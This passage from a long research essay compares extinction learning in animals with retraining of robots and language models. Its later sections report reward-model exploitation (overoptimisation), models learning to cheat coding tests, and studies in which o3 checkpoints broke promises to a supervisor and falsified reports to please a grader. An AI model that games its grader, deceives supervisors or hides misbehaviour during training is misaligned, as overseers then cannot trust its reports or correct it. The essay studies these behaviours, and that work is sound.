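where η is the learning rate. A small error changes the old memory little because there is little to correct. A very large one also changes it little, because the learner blames a new cause. The old memory changes most in between.

### Abrupt and gradual extinction

These numbers are the author's own illustration. An animal has had ten trials, one time step apart, with a shock of strength 1, so w = 1. Let α = 0.1, σ² = 0.1 and η = 0.5. The first part of the score is 2.93 for the old cause (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) and 0.1 for a new cause.

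In abrupt extinction, the shocks stop all at once. On the first trial without one, the old cause's prediction is off by 1, which multiplies its score by 0.0067, to about 0.02. The new cause's score stays at 0.1, so the old cause has a probability of 16%, and w falls to 0.92. From then on, the model attributes the trials almost entirely to the new cause.

In gradual extinction, the shock weakens by 0.1 on each trial and reaches zero on the tenth. The prediction from the old cause is never far off, so the probability of that cause stays at about 97% or more, and the learner keeps correcting the old memory.

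| | Abrupt | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error of the old cause | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Old cause's prediction after ten trials | 0.87 | 0.11 |
| Shock expected one step later | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Shock expected 100 steps later | 0.27 | 0.07 |

The last two rows show the average of all the causes' predictions, weighted by each cause's probability. After abrupt extinction, expectation rises with time (spontaneous recovery) because the extinction trials are no longer much more recent than the training trials. After gradual extinction, little expectation is left to recover.

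The steps needn't be so small. With these settings, a single half-strength shock before the shocks stop would give the old cause a 63% probability on the first shock-free trial. A learner that expected less variation would need smaller steps, so using the model to choose step sizes requires some way of measuring how much variation the learner expects.

### How the model explains the reminder

Gershman and colleagues suggest that an animal goes on thinking about the reminder during the gap before extinction, and their model allows up to three rounds of inference and learning in that time. With the numbers above, the old cause's probability rises from 16% to 30% and then 59% over three rounds, while its shock prediction falls to 0.92, 0.78 and 0.55. Each reduction makes the missing shock less surprising, which makes the old cause more likely. The learner then probably assigns the next trial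 without a shock to the old cause too, and extinction rewrites the old memory. In ordinary extinction, the second trial comes too soon for these repeated rounds. After a very long gap, the learner assigns the next trial to a new cause because so much time has passed.

The model also helps explain why strong or old memories are harder to rewrite. A strong memory produces a larger prediction error, and an old one is less likely to share a cause with a recent event, so in both cases the learner is more likely to infer a new cause. In one failed experiment in mice, the reminder came 29 days after learning, compared with one day in the study by Monfils and colleagues. But a longer delay can't explain the failure of Chalkia and colleagues, who kept the original timing.

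If the reminder has no reliable effect, the repeated rounds explain something that doesn't happen. The distinction between old and new causes could still hold without them, since it also explains why so much of the old memory remains after ordinary extinction. Gershman and colleagues propose testing the rounds directly by keeping animals busy with another task during the gap, which should stop the reminder from working.

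### Ordinary network training has no such window

In some artificial networks, change does depend on recall, because their designers built it in. Gershman and colleagues describe a model by Osan and colleagues in which the network settles into one stored pattern and then modifies it. A moderate mismatch with the network's current input weakens the old pattern, while a large mismatch causes the network to store a new one.

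Language models are usually trained differently. At each step, an algorithm calculates how a small change to each weight, an adjustable number in the network, would affect the error on the current examples, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Weights aren't known to become easier to change for a period after recall, and a trainer doesn't have to make a memory changeable before altering it.

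The choice of examples may still matter, because the computations behind an old behaviour may change little if the retraining examples never use them. This is one argument for training a model from states where the bad behaviour is already under way. The latent-cause model suggests a separate hypothesis, that a network will keep more of its old behaviour if the retraining examples are easy for it to distinguish from the earlier ones. Researchers could test this by retraining some copies of a network on abrupt changes and others on gradual changes, then returning each copy to the original conditions.

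## Simulated robots: keeping, replacing or freezing the critic and the policy

A simulated robot's critic and policy are usually separate neural networks, so engineers can keep one and replace the other, or freeze either while the rest of the system learns. Psychologists cannot replace a rat's value estimates in this way. Several groups have run such experiments on simulated robots since 2023, mostly to make robots learn faster. Their results show how a critic and a policy affect each other when only one of them has changed.

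### Why the critic usually learns faster

In the lever-pressing example, a fast critic preserved an old preference because the prediction error disappeared before the policy had changed much. Engineers still have a good reason to make the critic fast, because every change in the policy puts the critic's predictions slightly out of date. If the policy changes slowly, the critic can catch up between changes, and the policy learns from predictions that are nearly correct.

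Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) designed a family of actor-critic algorithms around this idea. In a longer paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, they prove that the algorithms work if the two learning rates meet certain conditions. Let γ_k be the size of the critic's k-th update and β_k the size of the policy's. Both must shrink over time, slowly enough that learning never stalls but quickly enough that random errors average out. A further condition separates the two speeds:

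Σ (β_k / γ_k)^d < ∞, for some d > 0

The ratio of the policy's step size to the critic's must therefore shrink toward zero. For example, the condition holds if the critic's steps shrink as 1/k^0.6 and the policy's as 1/k, where k is the number of updates. The critic's steps are then about 6 times as large as the policy's after 100 updates, 40 times after 10,000 and 250 times after a million.

Under these and some other conditions, the policy gets arbitrarily close to one that no small change would improve, though this may not be the best possible policy. The critic doesn't have to predict every value correctly, because updating the policy requires only the part of the values that shows which way to change it.

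### Reversing the speeds

Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022), in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*, asked what happens if the policy learns faster than the critic. The critic usually learns faster, which makes learning resemble policy iteration, a method that evaluates the current policy, improves it, and repeats. With the speeds reversed, learning resembles value iteration. The policy quickly finds the best actions according to the current values, and the critic then moves those values a small step towards what the actions lead to.

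Bhatnagar and colleagues proved that the reversed order also ends close to the best policy, at least when the critic stores a separate value for each situation. In simulations with up to 10,000 situations and eight actions, the reversed order was about as accurate as the usual one and took about as much computation. In 2025, Panda and Bhatnagar extended the theory to critics that estimate values from features shared between situations. Their later paper, *Improving Sample Complexity of Critic-Actor Algorithms*, changed the learning rates and showed that the experience needed then grows roughly with the inverse square of the acceptable error, so halving the error takes about four times as much experience. This version was competitive with well-known algorithms on standard simulated control tasks.

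A fast critic is therefore a design choice, not something all learning requires. If the policy learned faster than the critic, it would follow the critic's current predictions, and old behaviour would persist mainly because the old value estimates were slow to change.

The proofs give limited guidance about retraining because they describe where learning ends, not what the learner loses on the way. They also assume that the learner never stops trying any action. Bhatnagar and colleagues require it to update every action in every situation a minimum share of the time. But a retrained robot may go a million steps without trying an action it used to take, and during that time nothing corrects what it learned about that action.

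### Learning from recordings, then by acting

The robots in the experiments learn in two stages. In pretraining, they learn from recordings of other programs or people doing a task. Each recorded step contains a situation, the action taken, the reward and the next situation. In fine-tuning, the robots act for themselves and learn from the results. Typical tasks are walking an ant-like robot through a maze, moving cubes with a robot arm and opening cupboards in a simulated kitchen. The critic usually estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in situation s.

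Recordings don't show what most possible actions would have led to. A critic can easily overrate some of these untried actions, and a policy that learned from it would then choose them. The method conservative Q-learning (CQL) guards against this by lowering the critic's value estimates for actions that the recordings don't contain. The resulting estimates are pessimistic, which is useful as long as the robot can't check them by acting.

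### Keeping both: more accurate values, worse behaviour

The simplest way to fine-tune is to keep both the critic and the policy and continue training them. Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023) found in *Cal-QL* that robots pretrained with CQL often got worse when fine-tuned this way, then spent much of their new experience regaining their original performance.

The cause was the critic's pessimism. Suppose that a good action is worth 0.8, but the critic rates it at 0.2. While exploring, the robot tries a clumsy action that is worth 0.4. The critic learns this value, which is twice its estimate for the good action, so the policy switches to the clumsy one. Even though the clumsy action's estimate is now accurate, the critic ranks the two actions wrongly until it also corrects its estimate for the good action. In a test where a robot arm had to put an object in a bowl, performance recovered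 as the critic's values rose to a realistic scale.

Nakamoto and colleagues changed one line of the method to prevent this. Their version, Cal-QL, stops lowering an estimate once it falls below the reward that the recorded behaviour later earned from the same situation. If that reward was 0.5 in the example, the critic would rate the good action at about 0.5 or more, so the clumsy one at 0.4 would no longer look better.

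Across 11 tasks, fine-tuning raised CQL's average score from 42 to 71 out of 100, and Cal-QL's from 44 to 90. The difference was greatest when a robot hand had to turn a pen, where CQL fell from 55 to 13 and Cal-QL rose from 79 to 99. Cal-QL's higher starting score on that task shows that part of its advantage arose in pretraining. When robots kept CQL's critic but switched to an ordinary learning rule, without the pessimism, at the start of fine-tuning, their average score fell from 42 to 29.

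The variety of the recordings also mattered. In a maze where the recordings covered only one route, CQL's values were far too low, and its performance dropped when fine-tuning began and did not recover. With varied recordings of a similar maze, CQL and Cal-QL did about equally well.

### Dropping the old data: temporary and lasting losses

Nakamoto and colleagues kept the old recordings and mixed them with the new experience. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*, studied retraining without the old recordings. On one of the kitchen tasks, the success rate of robots pretrained with CQL or IQL, another common method, fell to nearly zero and never recovered. Robots pretrained with Cal-QL also did worse at first and then recovered, but they struggled to improve on their starting success rate.

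Zhou and colleagues call a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning "unlearning" if the robot may still recover from it, and "forgetting" if the damage makes recovery nearly impossible. This resembles the distinction between suppression and erasure, but it is based only on performance. A robot that recovers quickly might have kept its old policy or relearned a damaged one with the help of savings.

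To test the effect of the old recordings, the researchers set their share of the data in each update to 0%, 5%, 10% or 25%. The critic's errors on new experience stayed small in every case, but its errors on the old recordings grew as their share fell. A critic can therefore appear accurate on everything the robot currently does while its estimates for what the robot used to do are badly wrong.

The errors also spread, because the value of an action includes the value expected from the next step. If the robot's next action is unfamiliar, a pessimistic critic underestimates its value, which lowers the estimate for the current action and then for the one before it. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". The critic's values eventually recovered, but by then the policy had lost its skills, the opposite of the lever-pressing example, where the policy survived after the value estimate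 disappeared.

Their remedy, Warm-Start Reinforcement Learning (WSRL), begins with a short warm-up in which the robot acts for 5,000 steps with its pretrained policy frozen. The critic and the policy then start learning from that experience and from what follows, using an ordinary rule without added pessimism. WSRL still lost some performance at first, but it recovered quickly and did better than the earlier methods on seven tasks.

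Further tests showed which parts of the method mattered:

- Without the warm-up, learning was worse or much less reliable. Taking the same number of steps from the old recordings instead did not work as well, so the experience had to come from the robot's own policy.
- Keeping the pretrained policy was essential for fast learning in the kitchen.
- Keeping the pretrained critic sped up learning in the mazes but brought no additional benefit in some other tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the maze recordings were more varied and had produced a better critic.

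The researchers also measured how far the policy had moved from its pretrained version. It had changed little in situations the robot met during fine-tuning and more in others. A robot can therefore have a high success rate even though it would now act differently in situations it no longer meets.

In one test, a real robot arm had to fit a plastic block into a frame. After pretraining, it succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts. After 11 minutes of warm-up and 7 minutes of learning, it succeeded in all 20. Another method that had the same recordings but no pretraining still failed every attempt after 50 minutes.

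### Keeping the policy and replacing the critic

If a pretrained critic can do so much harm, engineers might do better to discard it. *Efficient Online RL Fine Tuning with Offline Pre-trained Policy Only* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) first shows why they can't simply replace it with a random one. Updates based on random values make a good policy worse before the critic has learned anything useful.

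Xiao and colleagues then paired the same policy, which scored 48 on a simulated running robot, with critics that had different histories. One critic had been pretrained on recordings. Three others came from an ordinary training run without recordings, at points where the policies they had trained with scored 12, 42 and 52. With any of these three, the robot improved faster and ended with a higher score than with the pretrained critic, although its score dropped at first with the critic from the 12-point stage.

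The pretrained critic lost its bias slowly. After 500,000 steps of fine-tuning, it still undervalued actions that the recordings had not covered, which kept the policy close to its earlier behaviour. Value estimates are therefore not always the part of a system that changes quickly, even when engineers intend them to be.

Xiao and colleagues propose freezing the policy while a new critic learns. During this stage the robot mostly follows its policy but occasionally acts at random, so that the critic also learns about other actions. Both networks then learn together. Without the first stage, the robot failed completely on difficult tasks.

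A weak policy could still get worse for a while once both networks were learning. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the changing policy and a critic that has not yet adjusted to it. Updating the critic 16 times per step instead of 4 made the drop smaller, as Konda and Tsitsiklis's theory would suggest, but did not remove it. Training the policy to imitate the experience gathered so far removed the drop but lowered final performance on some tasks. When the policy imitated only the latest 20,000 steps, it improved faster at first and then collapsed.

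### A fresh critic with a short warm-up

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* and train no critic during pretraining. The policy learns only to imitate the recordings. They then warm up a new critic with 10,000 updates, which is about 0.5% of all training and takes around 30 seconds. Unlike Xiao and colleagues, they keep the old recordings and use them for the warm-up.

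Li, Zhang and colleagues tested discarding the critic with four algorithms on five groups of simulated tasks and three tasks recorded from human operators. This generally matched or beat the usual approach of keeping the old critic. One algorithm gained most on a puzzle in which a robot arm presses buttons, with success rising from less than 0.4 to about 0.7. On the tasks with human recordings, the two approaches mostly tied. The researchers conclude that discarding the critic helps most when its values fit the new conditions badly.

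For three of the four algorithms, the comparison changes both the critic and the policy, because the critic normally influences the policy during pretraining and omitting it produces a different policy. The fourth algorithm, QC, is a cleaner test because its behaviour model only imitates data and the critic only chooses among that model's proposals. With QC, the fresh critic brought moderate gains on the button puzzle and on moving three cubes, and made little difference on the other simulated tasks. The old critic was therefore some hindrance in itself, but it probably doesn't account for all of the larger gains.

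Li, Zhang and colleagues also tested letting the fresh critic influence the policy during the warm-up. This generally improved later learning, even though a random critic did damage in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues. The likely reason is that the policy was still learning to imitate the recordings, which kept it near its old behaviour while the critic improved. The length of the warm-up mattered little, although training could become unstable without one.

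### Freezing the model of past behaviour

All these methods eventually let the whole policy change, but *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) divides the policy into two parts and freezes one permanently. The frozen part is a behaviour model that has learned from the recordings what kinds of action are usual in each situation. The other part uses the critic to turn the behaviour model's proposals into a decision.

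In IFQL, the simplest of the three algorithms, the behaviour model proposes 32 or 64 actions and the robot performs the one that the critic rates highest. QC works similarly but proposes sequences of five actions. FQL trains a separate network to choose actions that the critic rates highly and that stay close to what the behaviour model would propose.

During fine-tuning, engineers usually keep training the behaviour model to imitate the available data. This keeps it stable as long as the data include the old recordings. Without them, the model learns to imitate only the robot's own recent actions. Islam and colleagues compared continued imitation with freezing the behaviour model during fine-tuning. They used 35 tasks in seven groups, with a million updates of pretraining followed by a million steps of fine-tuning. Freezing was better overall for all three algorithms tested, though by varying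 amounts.

For two groups of tasks, they also tried stopping the imitation partway through. The final success rates were:

| When imitation stopped | Moving two cubes | Ant-like robot moving a football |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| After 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| After 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| After 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

The size of the benefit is less certain than its direction. In a separate comparison with FQL on the same two groups, success was 0.98 and 0.30 with freezing, and zero in both with continued imitation. Each configuration had only three training runs per task.

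Continued imitation damaged the behaviour model first. Within 100,000 steps, the model had become much worse at reproducing recorded actions held back for testing. Its proposals became less varied, so the robot repeated a narrow range of movements and the critic had little varied experience to learn from. The critic then became worse at telling the most successful recordings from the least successful. Imitation training doesn't act on the critic directly, so it could only have harmed the critic through the experience the robot collected.

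Making the imitation ten times weaker or stronger did not prevent the collapse, and neither did clearing the running averages that the optimiser keeps from earlier updates. Starting with 25,000 steps of the pretrained robot's own experience prevented total failure, but freezing still gave better results. The warm-up that protects the critic therefore only partly remedies damage to the behaviour model.

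### Why a simple Gaussian policy fails

Freezing did not help every kind of policy. When Islam and colleagues replaced IFQL's behaviour model with a Gaussian one, which represents the usual actions as a bell curve around a single average, the robot no longer succeeded at all.

Suppose that a robot arm has five motors and that the recordings contain two ways round an obstacle, one with every motor at +1 and the other with every motor at −1. The usual Gaussian model fits a separate bell curve to each motor. Each curve has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the most likely proposal is halfway between the two routes and hits the obstacle. Any one motor is within 0.1 of +1 in about 4.8% of proposals, but all five are that close to +1, or all five that close to −1, in only about one proposal in two million. A critic choosing from 32 proposals would almost never have a good one to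 pick.

The two types of behaviour model that worked well for Islam and colleagues are more flexible. They turn random numbers into an action through a series of small adjustments, so they can learn both routes without mixing them.

They also cite the failure of an algorithm called ReBRAC as evidence against Gaussian policies. It collapsed whether or not its policy kept imitating. But ReBRAC has no separate behaviour model to freeze, so it could equally have failed because it lacked a stable source of old actions. The experiment with IFQL is better evidence because it changed only the type of model.

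A good frozen model is also useless if it can't affect what the robot does. Removing the part of FQL's training that keeps the acting network close to the behaviour model reduced success to zero in both groups of tasks, even though the frozen network still contained the old knowledge.

### What each intervention preserved

| Kept from pretraining | Changed in fine-tuning | What happened to the old skill | Source |
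|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, pessimistic critic, recordings | Policy and critic | Often fell until the critic's values became realistic | Nakamoto and colleagues |
| Policy and critic | Policy and critic, without the recordings | Sometimes lost for good; a warm-up allowed quick recovery | Zhou and colleagues |
| Policy | New critic, then both, without the recordings | Declined unless the critic learned first | Xiao and colleagues |
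| Policy and recordings | New critic with a short warm-up, then both | Generally survived and improved | Li, Zhang and colleagues |
| Behaviour model (frozen) and critic | Critic, without the recordings | Proposals survived, and choices among them improved | Islam and colleagues |
| Behaviour model (still imitating) and critic | Both, without the recordings | Old proposals disappeared and success fell | Islam and colleagues |

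Li, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, propose that engineers should compare the pretrained policy with the behaviour in the recordings and preserve whichever gets more reward. They tested this rule in 63 combinations of task, recordings and pretraining method. The policy was clearly better in 32 of them, and methods that protect it did better in 24 of those. The recordings were clearly better in 23, and methods that reuse them did better in 19 of those. In the other 8, the policy and the recordings were about equal, and the rule predicted that the two kinds of method would perform equally well, but they did so in only 2. The rule is useful when there is a clear difference, but it doesn't identify which skills a robot will lose.

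### Old actions that only the critic holds back

These results suggest a risk that none of the studies tested. A frozen behaviour model keeps proposing every kind of action it learned from the recordings, including any that are no longer wanted. In an algorithm such as IFQL, the critic alone determines which of the proposed actions the robot performs. If an unwanted action makes up 1% of the proposals, it will be among 32 candidates about 28% of the time and among 64 candidates about 47% of the time, and the critic has to reject it each time.

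Retraining the critic would change such a robot's behaviour at once, because the robot uses the critic's ratings for every choice. The robot would resemble the rats that had learned a place and changed course after latent extinction, rather than those that kept turning left. But the unwanted action would only be suppressed. It could return without any relearning if an engineer restored the old critic, or if the robot entered a situation where the new critic had too little training to rate the action correctly.

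Continued imitation might remove the unwanted action more thoroughly. As the robot stopped performing it, the behaviour model would have fewer examples to imitate and would propose it less often. But in the experiments of Islam and colleagues, the same process also removed useful actions. The removal may also be incomplete. Robots that stopped imitating after 800,000 steps did better than those that never stopped, so some of the old actions may have survived until then, although the critic could also have learned to choose better from those that were left.

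All these studies measured success at a task, and fine-tuning generally rewarded the same task as pretraining. None of them penalised a previously good action and then checked whether it returned. To test this, researchers could pretrain a robot on recordings that include a distinctive action, such as pushing one cube aside with another, and then penalise that action in fine-tuning. They would freeze the behaviour model in some copies and let it keep learning by imitation in others. Once every copy had stopped performing the action, they could switch off all learning, restore each copy's old critic, and count how often the action reappeared.

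## Language models: retraining the reward model while the policy carries on

Some of the simulated robots used their critic to choose every movement, so a new critic would change their behaviour at once. A language model normally writes its replies without using a reward model, so a corrected reward model changes those replies only through further training on answers the policy writes. The policy's old behaviour therefore limits what it can learn from the new scores.

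### Four rounds of correction

Reward models need correcting because policies learn to exploit them. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training a policy against a fixed reward model almost always raises the scores that model gives, but quality as people would judge it rises only for a time and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation. A common remedy is to collect comparisons of the policy's latest answers, train a new reward model on them, and train the policy again. Repeated rounds are normal, and Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, describes modern training as many cycles of writing, scoring and updating.

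Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested how well the remedy works. They replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 7 billion weights so they could check answer quality at every stage. The policy had 410 million weights, and the reward models it trained against had 70 million in the main experiments.

The experiment had four rounds. In each, the latest policy wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the gold model picked the better answer in each pair. A new reward model learned from these choices, and a policy then trained against it for 6,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues compared three starting points for that policy:

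- the base policy, which had learned only to imitate good answers and had never trained against a reward model
- the policy from the end of the previous round
- a blend, made by averaging the weights from the start and the end of the previous round in a chosen proportion.

Restarting from the base policy worked best. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy moved far enough from the base policy. By the fourth round, policies could move just as far and keep a positive score, because the newer reward models matched the gold model more closely. The gains shrank after the third round, and a little overoptimisation remained. Reward models trained on comparisons from every round gave the best results.

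Policies that continued from the previous round did far worse. They exploited the first reward model and then the second, and their average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth round. Policies that restarted from the base, using the same method of sampling comparisons from past rounds, improved every time. Blending helped on average, and more so with a larger reward model, but it did not fix the runs with the worst exploitation.

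Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to the policy's answers, which had become so uniform after long training that a new reward model had few distinct answers to reward. The reward model may also have been part of the problem, since comparisons between two bad answers teach it little about good ones. Each run trained its own reward models, so the results can't separate these explanations, but giving a stuck policy the reward model from a successful run would.

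The gold score also doesn't show whether a policy kept its first exploit or found a new one in each reward model. Restarting discards the policy that learned the exploit, which avoids the problem but doesn't solve it. The policies were tiny by current standards. Wolf and colleagues cite earlier evidence that policy size does not change the general course of overoptimisation, but that evidence came from a single round, so it doesn't show whether larger policies recover better.

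### A critic that began as a reward model

Developers who train with PPO have often started the critic as a copy of the reward model, since both networks turn text into a number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that, on mathematics problems that need long written reasoning, this choice made the policy's answers much shorter and its results worse as soon as training began.

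A reward model learns to score only finished answers, so it tends to give incomplete ones low scores. The copied critic therefore undervalued the early part of every answer. Its predictions rose as the policy wrote, so each new token appeared better than expected, and the earliest tokens received the most undeserved credit.

An invented example shows how this can favour stopping early. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the policy is right half the time, so the true value is 0 throughout. Answers run to 1,000 tokens, and the copied critic's prediction climbs steadily from −1 to 0. PPO judges a token by adding up the prediction errors that follow it, giving each error λ times the weight of the one before, where λ is usually 0.95. Halfway through, the critic predicts −0.5, and the policy can do one of two things:

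- If it keeps writing, each further token brings an error of 0.001, and the weighted sum is about 0.001/(1 − 0.95) = 0.02.
- If it stops and answers, the reward arrives at once. Even if stopping early cuts its success rate to 35%, the expected reward is −0.3, which is 0.2 better than predicted.

Training would then credit stopping ten times as much as continuing, although stopping makes the answers worse.

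The critic's errors were also hard to correct, because the critic was trained with the same λ. The influence of the final reward shrinks by 5% with each token further back, so in a long answer it barely changes the early predictions. Only 0.6% of it is left 100 tokens before the end.

Yuan and colleagues made two changes. In value pretraining, they froze the policy, had it write answers, and trained the critic on how those answers scored before ordinary training began, much like the warm-ups that protected robots from a new critic. They also set λ to 1 for the critic, so that every prediction learned from the full final reward, and kept 0.95 or a similar value for the policy. They tested a model with 32 billion weights on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens:

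| Training method | Problems solved on one attempt |
|---|---|
| PPO, critic copied from the reward model | 5.6% |
| PPO with value pretraining, same λ for critic and policy | 29.4% |
| PPO with value pretraining and separate λ | 41.9% |
| GRPO, no critic | 35.8% |

With twice the token limit, the repaired PPO solved 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. The second row probably overstates the effect of pretraining alone, because its mathematics score is identical to that of a run with λ set to 1 for both networks, so λ seems to have changed as well.

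During value pretraining, the critic's error fell quickly at first and then slowly. Yuan and colleagues think the critic first learned the right range of scores and only later which tokens lead to a good answer. Pretraining for 100 steps gave better results than 50, so the slow stage seems to matter, though 150 steps did worse than 100.

A badly matched critic destroyed a useful skill the policy already had, as happened with some of the robots. But in the lever-pressing example, the fast critic left an old preference in place.

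### Comparing answers without a critic

*The Five Stages of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO as the usual training algorithm as of June 2026. It has no critic that could lag. If the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, the learning signal for answer i is its score minus the group's average:

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_8)/8

Standard GRPO then divides the result by the spread of the group's scores. Yuan and colleagues describe comparing each score with the average score of the other answers, which gives the same numbers multiplied by 8/7. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

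Suppose developers replace a reward model that favoured flattery with one that scores frank answers 1 and flattering answers 0. If one answer in a group of eight is frank and the rest are flattering, the average score is 0.125. A, the score minus that average, is then 0.875 for the frank answer and −0.125 for each of the others. The new scores take full effect in the first group because the average comes from that group's own scores, so there is no old expectation to unlearn.

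But if all eight answers flatter, every score equals the average and the policy learns nothing from the group. PPO would have responded differently, because a critic still predicting the old high scores would have produced negative errors until its predictions fell to match the new ones.

### Behaviour that rarely appears in a group

If a policy behaves in a certain way with probability p, the chance that at least one of eight answers shows the behaviour is 1 − (1 − p)⁸. At a probability of 0.001, that is about 0.8%, or one group in 125. Larger groups help only in proportion:

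| Probability per answer | Groups of 8 that contain it | Groups of 16 that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.16% |

Training seldom corrects a bad behaviour that has become rare. Likewise, a policy that almost always flatters seldom writes the frank answer that a new reward model would favour, so training has few chances to reinforce it.

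Correction also slows as the probability p of the unwanted answer falls. In the simplest case, with two possible answers whose scores differ by a fixed amount, the average update to the policy's preference is proportional to p × (1 − p). The same update also changes a small probability less than a moderate one. Once p is small, it therefore falls at a rate proportional to p², and going from 1% to 0.1% takes nearly ten times as many groups as going from 10% to 1%.

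Large runs partly make up for this. Lambert mentions a model called Beam, whose reinforcement learning used more than 100 million attempts. A behaviour with a steady probability of 0.1% would appear about 100,000 times in such a run. Behaviour that only certain prompts trigger is a greater difficulty. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained a small model on 2,400 prompts with 16 answers each. In a run of that size, a behaviour with a probability of 0.1% on every prompt would appear about 38 times. If only 24 of the prompts could trigger it, at the same rate, the chance of seeing it at least once would be 32%.

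The arithmetic treats each behaviour separately, but a network's behaviours share weights, so correcting a common kind of flattery may also reduce a rare kind that training never sampled. Experiments are needed to measure how large this effect is.

GRPO resembles ordinary extinction, since Goodman and Packard's rats mostly stopped turning left only after making the turn and finding no food. Likewise, if a new reward model would give an answer a low score, that has no direct effect on the policy until the policy writes the answer. But the rats still made the old turn on most runs when extinction began, so they had many chances to unlearn it. A language model gets few such chances if the behaviour is already rare when retraining begins.

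Training can also change a trait that the reward model does not score. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait correlates with success. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, the reward depended on the quality of an action. Traits that tended to accompany good actions spread, while those that tended to accompany bad actions declined. An old behaviour could therefore survive retraining if it often occurs in answers that the new reward model scores highly for other reasons.

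### A policy that models its grader

Working out what the grader rewards is a trait that could accompany high scores on almost any task. A grader here is whatever scores the model's work, such as a reward model or a set of automatic tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "reward-seeking" for behaviour that depends on what a model believes its grader rewards. Here, "believes" means only that the model answers and acts as if something were true.

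A model that acts to please its grader and one that acts on its developers' wishes behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them.

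The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool. It could finish the task only by breaking the promise. They did this with an early and a late checkpoint, a saved version of the model, from one training run of OpenAI's o3 without safety training:

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty |
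|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, which tempted the model to falsify reports, gave the same pattern, as did neutral questions of coding style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across four checkpoints and 14 kinds of coding task, the late model on average sided with the grader more than the early one did, though the increase was weak or uncertain in some tasks. The model's choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader, such as those between users and leadership.

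The late checkpoint had broken its promise about 87% of the time before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded honesty made it break far fewer promises. Some of the drop may have come just from reading about honesty, since both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break fewer promises. Comparing the copies accounts for this, and the gap between them grew from 16 percentage points to 78.

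The method resembles the outcome-devaluation test, with the grader's preferences in place of the value of the food. But o3 became more sensitive to the grader with training, whereas Manusky and colleagues' mice became less sensitive to the outcome with more practice, as expected when a habit forms.

The variety of the training may explain the difference. The mice practised one response in one box, whereas o3 trained on many tasks, where a fixed response would often fail. In *Physics of RL*, a mathematical toy model, reward-seeking can win out even if it starts out very rare, as long as the training is varied enough. Training can reinforce attention to the grader in every task, but it reinforces a task-specific trick only when that task comes up. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, sets out a more general framework for measuring which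 training pressures make a trait spread.

The evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking is still limited. The o3 results come from a single run and mostly short coding tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ, so both results could be right. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust their documents and procedure many times to get reliable measurements, and they caution that a negative result on a new model could reflect a poor setup.

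We have better evidence that the method detects the trait when it is present. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests. On one question of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the cheating version. In a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points, and Redwood's researchers had independently judged that this model learned to cheat less thoroughly.

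When the reward model is corrected, a reward-seeking policy, unlike one with a fixed habit of flattery, might need only to learn that the grader's preferences had changed. It could then adjust in situations that training had never sampled, much as rats that had learned a place changed course after finding it empty. The sampling limit would matter less, but the change would also be easier to undo. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a summary of their work, Højmark and colleagues warn that training against misbehaviour may change only a model's beliefs about what is rewarded. The misbehaviour would then remain latent and could return without relearning if the model concluded that the grader had changed again or was gone.

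## Fine-tuned transformers: output changes quickly, representations slowly

When a language model stops giving an old kind of answer, its outputs can't show how much of the old learning is left. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) therefore examined both the outputs and the internals of small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks on an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on a version with half the rules deleted. The networks soon stopped using the deleted rules but could still interpret them for orders of magnitude more training steps.

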